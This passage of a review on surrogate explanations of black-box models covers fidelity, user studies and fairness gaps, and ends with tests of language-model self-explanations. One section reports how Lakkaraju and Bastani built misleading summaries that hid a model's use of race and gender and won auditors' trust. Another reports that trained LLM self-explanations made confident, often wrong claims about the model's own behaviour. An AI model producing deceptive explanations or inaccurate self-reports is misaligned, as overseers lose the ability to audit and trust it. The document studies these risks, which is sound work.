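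On the car data, the gap between separate and incremental formulas was 0.03 miles per gallon. The black box was wrong by about 3 miles per gallon on average, so few users would have reason to care about the difference. We need the studies with people to judge whether the adjustments make the summary easier to use.

### What people remembered about the house prices

In a first study, 14 students used some of the explanations while thinking aloud. Several liked the incremental format because it had fewer numbers to remember and showed how the two groups were related. One found it slower because it required extra addition. The incremental format therefore gives people less to remember than separate formulas do, but adds some arithmetic.

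The main study had 160 participants. A screening test on reading the explanations had excluded another 336 people. Each participant saw one type of explanation and worked through 30 houses, drawn from a set in which half were large. For each house, they first saw only its features and estimated both the explanation's output and the black box's prediction. They then saw the explanation, estimated the prediction again, and learned the right answer. At the end, they tried to recall the weights.

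The table groups the types of explanation as Bo and colleagues did in their comparisons.

| Measure | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide without seeing the explanation | 46.8 seconds (global, incremental) | 55.7 seconds (separate, local) |
| Error in estimating the explanation's output from memory | $134.2k (separate, incremental) | $231.6k (global, local) |
| Error in predicting the black box from memory | $172.6k (separate, incremental, local) | $270.1k (global) |
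| Error in predicting the black box with the explanation in view | $66.0k (separate, incremental, local) | $145.1k (global) |

Participants who had seen the global formula were among the worst at estimating its output, although Bo and colleagues had expected them to do best because the formula has the fewest numbers. A short explanation is evidently not always easy to apply from memory. The study doesn't show why, but participants may have found it hard to learn a formula whose answers often differed from the black box's predictions, which they saw after each house.

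The differences in fidelity are too small to explain the differences in people's predictions. For an equal mix of typical and large houses, the global formula's own error was about $81k, which is $27k more than the average of about $54k for the other three explanations. When participants predicted from memory, the difference in their errors was $97k. Even with the better explanations, their average error was $172.6k, more than three times the explanations' own error. These figures are only roughly comparable because the study used a selected set of 100 houses. But they suggest that most of the error arose when people recalled and applied the explanations, and that a formula that was easier to use would have helped them much more than one with slightly higher fidelity.

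Participants who could see the global formula's answer were still wrong by $145.1k on average. If they had copied the answer, their error would have been closer to the formula's own $81k. They seem to have adjusted the answer for the worse, perhaps because they had seen from the feedback that the formula was often wrong.

In the direct test of memory, the type of explanation made no significant difference to recall for most weights. The exception was the constant, which participants recalled with an error about $456k smaller after incremental explanations than after global or local ones. Incremental explanations were developed mainly to make recall easier, but they did not significantly improve it compared with separate formulas. Their clear advantage over separate formulas was that participants made decisions about 16% faster. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between formats, so they would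 not have shown the differences in participants' predictions.

The study tested only four features and a single split, on one subject that most people know something about. Two-thirds of those who took the screening test failed it, so the participants were a selected group. Bo and colleagues say that more splits would be harder to display and learn, and that the benefits may be smaller for experts. Lim also worked on COGAM and the comparison of rules and weights, so these three studies are not independent.

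### From two explanations to twenty

Bo and colleagues' study in effect tested K, with one formula in the global condition, two in the separate and incremental conditions, and a new one for each house in the local condition. People's predictions improved when they had two formulas instead of one, but we can infer little from this about summaries with four or 20 explanations. Gao and colleagues' user study included summaries of those sizes, but one was for cars and the other for film reviews, so it can't separate the effect of K from that of the subject.

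Rawshan and colleagues' model of memory gives some idea of what to expect, although they used it only for single global explanations. It gives each chunk an activation, which rises whenever the person uses the chunk and fades with time:

$$A = \ln\!\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta t_j}}\right) - (\text{mismatches with the cue}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\Delta t_j$ is the time since the $j$th use. The person can recall the chunk only if $A$ is above a threshold. When K is larger, the user practises each explanation less often, so its activation falls.

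Suppose a user has worked through 20 cases, one every 50 seconds, and the cases rotate through K groups. The next case needs the explanation the user has gone longest without using. The last column shows the chance that one of that explanation's weights is above the threshold, for an assumed threshold of −2 and a noise scale of 0.5.

| Explanations (K) | Times used | Seconds since last use | Activation before noise | Chance of recall |
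|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 0.07 | 98% |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | −0.69 | 93% |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | −1.48 | 74% |
| 10 | 2 | 500 | −2.57 | 24% |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | −3.45 | 5% |

The percentages depend on the assumed threshold and noise, and a user who practised for longer would do better. But whatever these values are, recall gets worse as K grows, even though m stays the same. A user with a printed summary avoids this problem but has to spend time finding the right explanation.

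The user can also recall a weight from the wrong explanation. With four groups, the weight for cylinders in the previous case's formula has an activation of −1.12 because the user has just practised it. The penalty of 1 for belonging to the wrong group lowers this to −2.12, below the right weight's −1.48. With the same noise as before, the wrong weight would still have the higher activation about 30% of the time.

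Sharing weights between formulas reduces both kinds of failure. If cylinders have the same weight in all four groups, the user practises that weight on every case, so the chance of recalling it rises from 74% to 98%, and it doesn't matter which formula it comes from. With only two groups, sharing raises the chance from 93% to 98%, a gain that a study of 160 people could easily miss. Bo and colleagues may therefore have tested their method where it helps least, and adjustments to a shared formula could help more in summaries with four or more explanations.

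## How a summary with high fidelity can still mislead

Suppose a summary agrees with a black box on 950 of 1,000 cases, and all 50 disagreements fall within one group of 100. Overall fidelity is 95%, but agreement within the group is only 50%, no better than a coin toss if the model has two labels. A reader who sees only the overall figure can't tell that the summary is useless for cases in that group.

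If overall agreement is $F$ and a group makes up a share $s$ of the cases, agreement within the group can be as low as $1-(1-F)/s$, or zero if that is negative.

| Group's share of cases | Lowest possible agreement if overall fidelity is 95% | Lowest possible agreement if overall fidelity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |

### Error concentrated in one group

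*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much fidelity differs between groups of people. The study explained neural networks and logistic regressions trained on four datasets, using local methods such as LIME and two global surrogates (a generalised additive model and a small decision tree). Overall fidelity was above 85%. The table shows how many percentage points below average fidelity was for the worst-served group when the explained model was a neural network.

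| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The problem is therefore serious on some datasets and almost absent on others, and an analyst can't tell which without measuring it. The shortfall from the average can also understate the difference between groups. On the income data, LIME's agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, three times the shortfall in the table. This is because the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the people, which pulled the average down. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that the worst-served group is not always the minority.

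Shorter explanations often widened the gaps in fidelity between groups. SHAP, a local method based on Shapley values, had no gap when it used every feature, because its contributions then add up exactly to the model's output. With fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and widened for LIME. Using fewer features had a less regular effect on the global surrogates. A limit on m can therefore reduce the reading for everyone but lower fidelity more for one group than for another.

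Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by giving extra weight to cases that a first surrogate got wrong. For LIME and the neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, though some gaps of one or two points remained. Balancing the groups in the training data for the decision trees didn't help on most datasets.

When errors are concentrated in one group, overall agreement can also fall because that group becomes more common. If the group of 100 in the opening example grew from 10% to 30% of the cases, overall agreement would fall from 95% to 85%, even though neither the model nor the summary had changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves more generally that a modest shift towards a rare region where an explanation is wrong reveals an error that the original average hid.

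In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested a surrogate's fidelity on districts outside the network's training range. He trained the network to predict California house prices in districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs (R²) for those districts and for the richest tenth, but only 29% for the poorest tenth. Part of that drop may be because the outputs vary less among poor districts, since the same amount of error then gives a lower R².

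### What to report besides the average

An analyst can report agreement for each group separately, along with the two measures that Balagopalan and colleagues propose: the worst group's shortfall and the average difference between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses both measures. For a summary of K explanations, the regions where each explanation applies are natural groups to start with. Yao and colleagues also recommend marking for users the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

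Fidelity measures how often a summary agrees with the model, but not the direction of its errors. Suppose a black box labels 30% of group A and 50% of group B as high-risk. A summary wrongly labels another 10% of group A as high-risk and wrongly removes the label from 10% of group B. Its fidelity is 90% for each group, but it labels 40% of both groups as high-risk. The summary hides the 20-point difference, so an unfair model looks fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in such a difference always equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors, which here are +10 and −10 points. Analysts who want to judge a model's fairness from a summary therefore need the signed errors as well as the fidelity.

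Explanations can also be longer for some groups than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) notes that this may impose a higher cognitive load on whoever examines the cases with longer explanations.

Agreement measured on a small group is imprecise. If a group has 50 cases and the true agreement is 90%, the measured figure will typically be off by about four percentage points. Analysts can also check only the groups they think of. A small decision tree trained to predict where the summary and the model disagree could find other groups, but only if there are enough disagreements to train it on.

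### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Even a summary that agrees with the model on every case may give the wrong reasons. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) gives a proof in which two features always have the same value. The black box predicts 1 when the second feature is at least zero, and the summary predicts 1 when the first feature is at least zero. The summary matches the black box on all the data, but it names a feature that the black box ignores and leaves out the only one it uses.

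Many features in real data are closely related. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear in the other features. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, a linear model could use race to compensate for non-linear effects it can't represent. The linear model's weight on race therefore doesn't establish that COMPAS uses race.

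Changing one feature at a time can distinguish the two explanations. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the summary would match the model only half the time if an analyst varied the features independently, with each equally likely to be positive or negative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that an explanation's fidelity depends on which queries the analyst uses, and that some sets of queries cannot distinguish rival explanations.

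A different risk with altered cases is that they may be unrealistic. A car with a huge engine and hardly any weight resembles nothing in the training data, so we may learn little about real cars from the model's output for it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) cites work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Altered cases therefore need to be ones that could plausibly occur.

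### How a summary can win unwarranted trust

Someone who wants to hide an objectionable feature can exploit these correlations. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a condition under which it is possible:

$$e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3 \le \text{largest error the user accepts}$$

$e_1$ is the error of the best ordinary summary. $e_2$ is how often the black box disagrees with the best model that avoids the objectionable features. It counts twice because the proof switches from the black box to that model and back. $e_3$ is the extra error from requiring a summary of that model to look acceptable too. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, a misleading summary exists with an error of at most 3.5%, so a user who accepts an error of 5% would not reject it.

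Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the effect with 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students looked at 37 features of defendants and most often said that a model should leave out race and gender and include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or failures to appear. The model was a set of rules, so they could show it to some participants directly.

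A modified version of MUSE, the two-level rule method, summarised the model while banning some features and rewarding others. Of the 47 students, 41 each saw either the model or one summary and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and both relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
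| Summary with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with only the two relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and fourth rows differ by only 0.7 points in fidelity but by 78 points in trust. The students' comments confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent this.

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If seven of ten people trusted the model after one summary and one of 11 did after seeing the model itself, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The study doesn't show how often ordinary methods mislead by accident, but they can. A method limited to a few features may keep only one of two that carry nearly the same information, and drop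 the one that matters to the user.

The other six students could explore the model with MUSE, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that exploration solves the problem, and exploration helps only users who can choose their own questions.

### Fidelity that the reader cannot reproduce

A fidelity score can also mislead when it comes from a calculation that no reader performs. Kumar and Ahuja found this in explanations of image classifiers. These explanations list concepts, such as a tyre or a windscreen, and give a number for the importance of each. Two earlier methods scored them by reconstructing the classifier's internal values from the concepts, in one case with an additional small neural network, and feeding those values back into the classifier. Neither method used the importance numbers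 shown to the user, so these could be completely wrong without lowering the score.

Kumar and Ahuja instead score the explanation with a simple linear formula that uses the importance numbers. They also propose testing a fidelity measure by replacing the concepts with random ones, which should lower the fidelity. Their measure passed this check, but the earlier ones failed. Under their measure, several methods with convincing pictures had low fidelity.

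A summary of K explanations can have the same fault if its score assumes perfect matching, as in the earlier example of ten constant "explanations". Comparing the summary's score with that of random explanations, scored in the same way, would reveal the fault.

### Testing what people infer from a few explanations

Users of local explanations often draw general conclusions from very few of them. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, SHAP gives the word "memorable" a contribution of 0.48 and "for" −0.02. A reader may conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores stop words such as "for" and "the".

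ExSum turns that conclusion into a rule that an analyst can test. The rule has a condition, which says which words it applies to, and a range in which their contributions should fall. Three measures describe its quality:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose contributions really fall in the range.
- Sharpness is one minus the chance that the contribution of a randomly chosen word falls in the range, so a vague rule scores low.

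For words more positive than "memorable", the natural guess is that they contribute between 0.48 and 1. This rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. To be right 90% of the time, the range must widen to between −0.01 and 1. That lowers sharpness to 28.6%, and the reader learns little more than that such words rarely count against a positive label. Another rule, that stop words contribute between −0.05 and 0.05, is valid for 64% of them, so more than a third have a noticeable effect.

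Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who looked at one, ten or 30 explanations and generalised in different ways. Readers who started from a belief about how the model should work usually formed rules of low validity. Others took the range containing the middle 90% of the contributions they had seen. With ten explanations, this range had a validity above 80% only for stop words, and only when the explanations were chosen at random.

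Submodular pick generally led to lower validity than random choice because it under-represents common words. It had helped people compare classifiers in experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, so a selection method that is good for finding faults can be worse for estimating typical behaviour. A third kind of simulated reader kept a separate range for every word it saw. After 30 explanations, it had more than 500 rules, which still covered less than 60% of the words.

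With a large sample of explanations and software for adjusting the ranges, Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules that covered every word. On 1,910 new sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. The ranges were so wide that a random contribution would fall within them about 74% of the time, so the rules' validity was only about 15 points above chance. Writing the rules still revealed that the contributions of stop words unexpectedly tended to be positive, apparently because SHAP removes words to measure their effect, and the model judged the resulting ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

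In the second task, the model decided whether two questions have the same meaning, and LIME estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues expected a word that appears in both questions to contribute about equally in each. Reaching 90% validity required a margin of 0.07 when the model predicted different meanings and 0.18 when it predicted the same meaning. For words without a match, they found a usable range only when the model predicted different meanings. Predictions of the same meaning were thus much harder to summarise, and an average over both kinds of prediction would have hidden this difference.

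The rules describe the contributions that SHAP or LIME assigns to features, not the model's outputs, so a reader who knows all nine rules may still be unable to predict the label of a new review. If SHAP or LIME misrepresents the model, a valid rule will repeat the error.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should not use a black box with a separate explanation. If an explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. When an explanation is inaccurate, an analyst also has to check two models for faults instead of one. Rudin would call most such explanations "summaries of predictions", because they show trends in the outputs rather than how the model computes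 them.

She proposes using a model that people can read directly instead. She disputes the common belief that this must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and earlier crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the scores will be based on at least one wrong input.

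The strength of the argument depends partly on whether a better interpretable model is available. Weld and Bansal, writing in the same year, note that interpretable models may perform worse than complex ones, while a simpler explanation can be fitted to whichever model currently performs best. They accept that the explanation may hide important details, and suggest letting users ask further questions until they are satisfied. But they report that additive models with pairwise interactions can compete with neural networks and random forests when the number of meaningful features is moderate. They and Rudin largely agree about that kind of data, so their disagreement matters more for images and text.

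An analyst can test whether a summary could replace its model by scoring both against the true answers. Suppose a model that chooses between two labels is right 85% of the time, and a summary agrees with it on 95% of cases. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the summary's accuracy is between 80% and 90%. If it is at least 85%, and other checks find no drawback, there is little reason to keep the model.

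Eshbaugh tested a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its R² against the true costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The comparison with true costs tests whether the surrogate keeps the network's predictive advantage, not whether it describes the network. An analyst who wants a simple predictor should fit it to the true outcomes.

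The surrogate's shortfall is suspiciously large, and details of the fitting or the test sample may explain part of it. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the 0.11 gap between them would be error in the network that a linear correction could remove, raising the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98.

People such as a defendant's lawyer or an outside auditor cannot replace a model like COMPAS, even when an accurate interpretable one exists. Rudin sees companies' profits from secret models as an obstacle that only policy can remove. An auditor can use a summary to form hypotheses to test. The COMPAS dispute shows the danger of stopping at the summary, but an auditor who can run the model could change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes.

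An explanation needs less fidelity to reveal a fault than to show that there is none. An explanation of a single prediction was still useful when it showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". But the law students who saw no mention of race were wrongly reassured.

Rudin's point that users don't know which tenth of cases a summary gets wrong is weaker if the summary shows where it is reliable. Suppose a summary with 90% fidelity matches the model on every case in half the input space and on 80% in the other half. A user who knows the boundary can rely on the summary in the first half and consult the model directly in the second. This only works if fidelity has been tested in each region and users can tell which region a case falls in. An overall figure of 90% doesn't give them either piece of information.

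### Must a simpler description be wrong somewhere?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation sufficiently simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. The paper measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs, and the result holds when the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

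The theorem doesn't establish where the errors occur or how often. Suppose a model follows a two-line rule for every car except one, which it recognises by a long, arbitrary list of attribute values. A summary that omits the exception is much shorter and wrong only about that car, which may never exist. Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some average error, but this summary has none if the exceptional car never appears in the data.

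A function that assigns yes or no at random to each of $N$ inputs needs about $N$ bits to describe. Rao concludes that nearly any shorter explanation will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. However, his counting argument supports this only for explanations shorter than about $0.18N$ bits, and trained models are far from random.

Program length is also a poor measure of cognitive load. A random number generator can be a very short program, but nobody could predict its output in their head. No practical method can calculate the shortest program for an arbitrary model either, so an analyst can't use the theorem to find the right K or m.

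*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, an AI system that performs well in it, an explanation short enough for people to interpret, and complete faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes all of the system's behaviour and distinguishes it from every other system. The paper concludes that complete faithfulness is often the condition to give up. Rudin starts from a similar conflict but would give up the black box. The theorem doesn't show which choice is better, because it doesn't measure how much harm the remaining errors do.

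### Tests on large language models

Large language models can describe their own behaviour in words, and a natural test of those descriptions is whether they help someone predict that behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes such a test, in which both people and language models acting as judges predict answers with and without explanations.

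In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted how another model would respond to variants of the prompt. Adding that model's own explanation did not improve their predictions, whether the explanation came from Qwen3-8B or the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones perform worse. The explanations contained specific, confident claims about what would change the response, many of them wrong. A strong observer could apparently do better by reading the transcript alone.

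The prompts in this test concerned unusual behaviour and mistakes, which may be harder to explain than ordinary responses. No people took part in this comparison. Each explanation covered a single response, so the result is only indirect evidence about short descriptions of a language model's overall behaviour. A direct test would give people a few such descriptions and ask them to predict the model's responses to new prompts, with a control group that saw only example responses.
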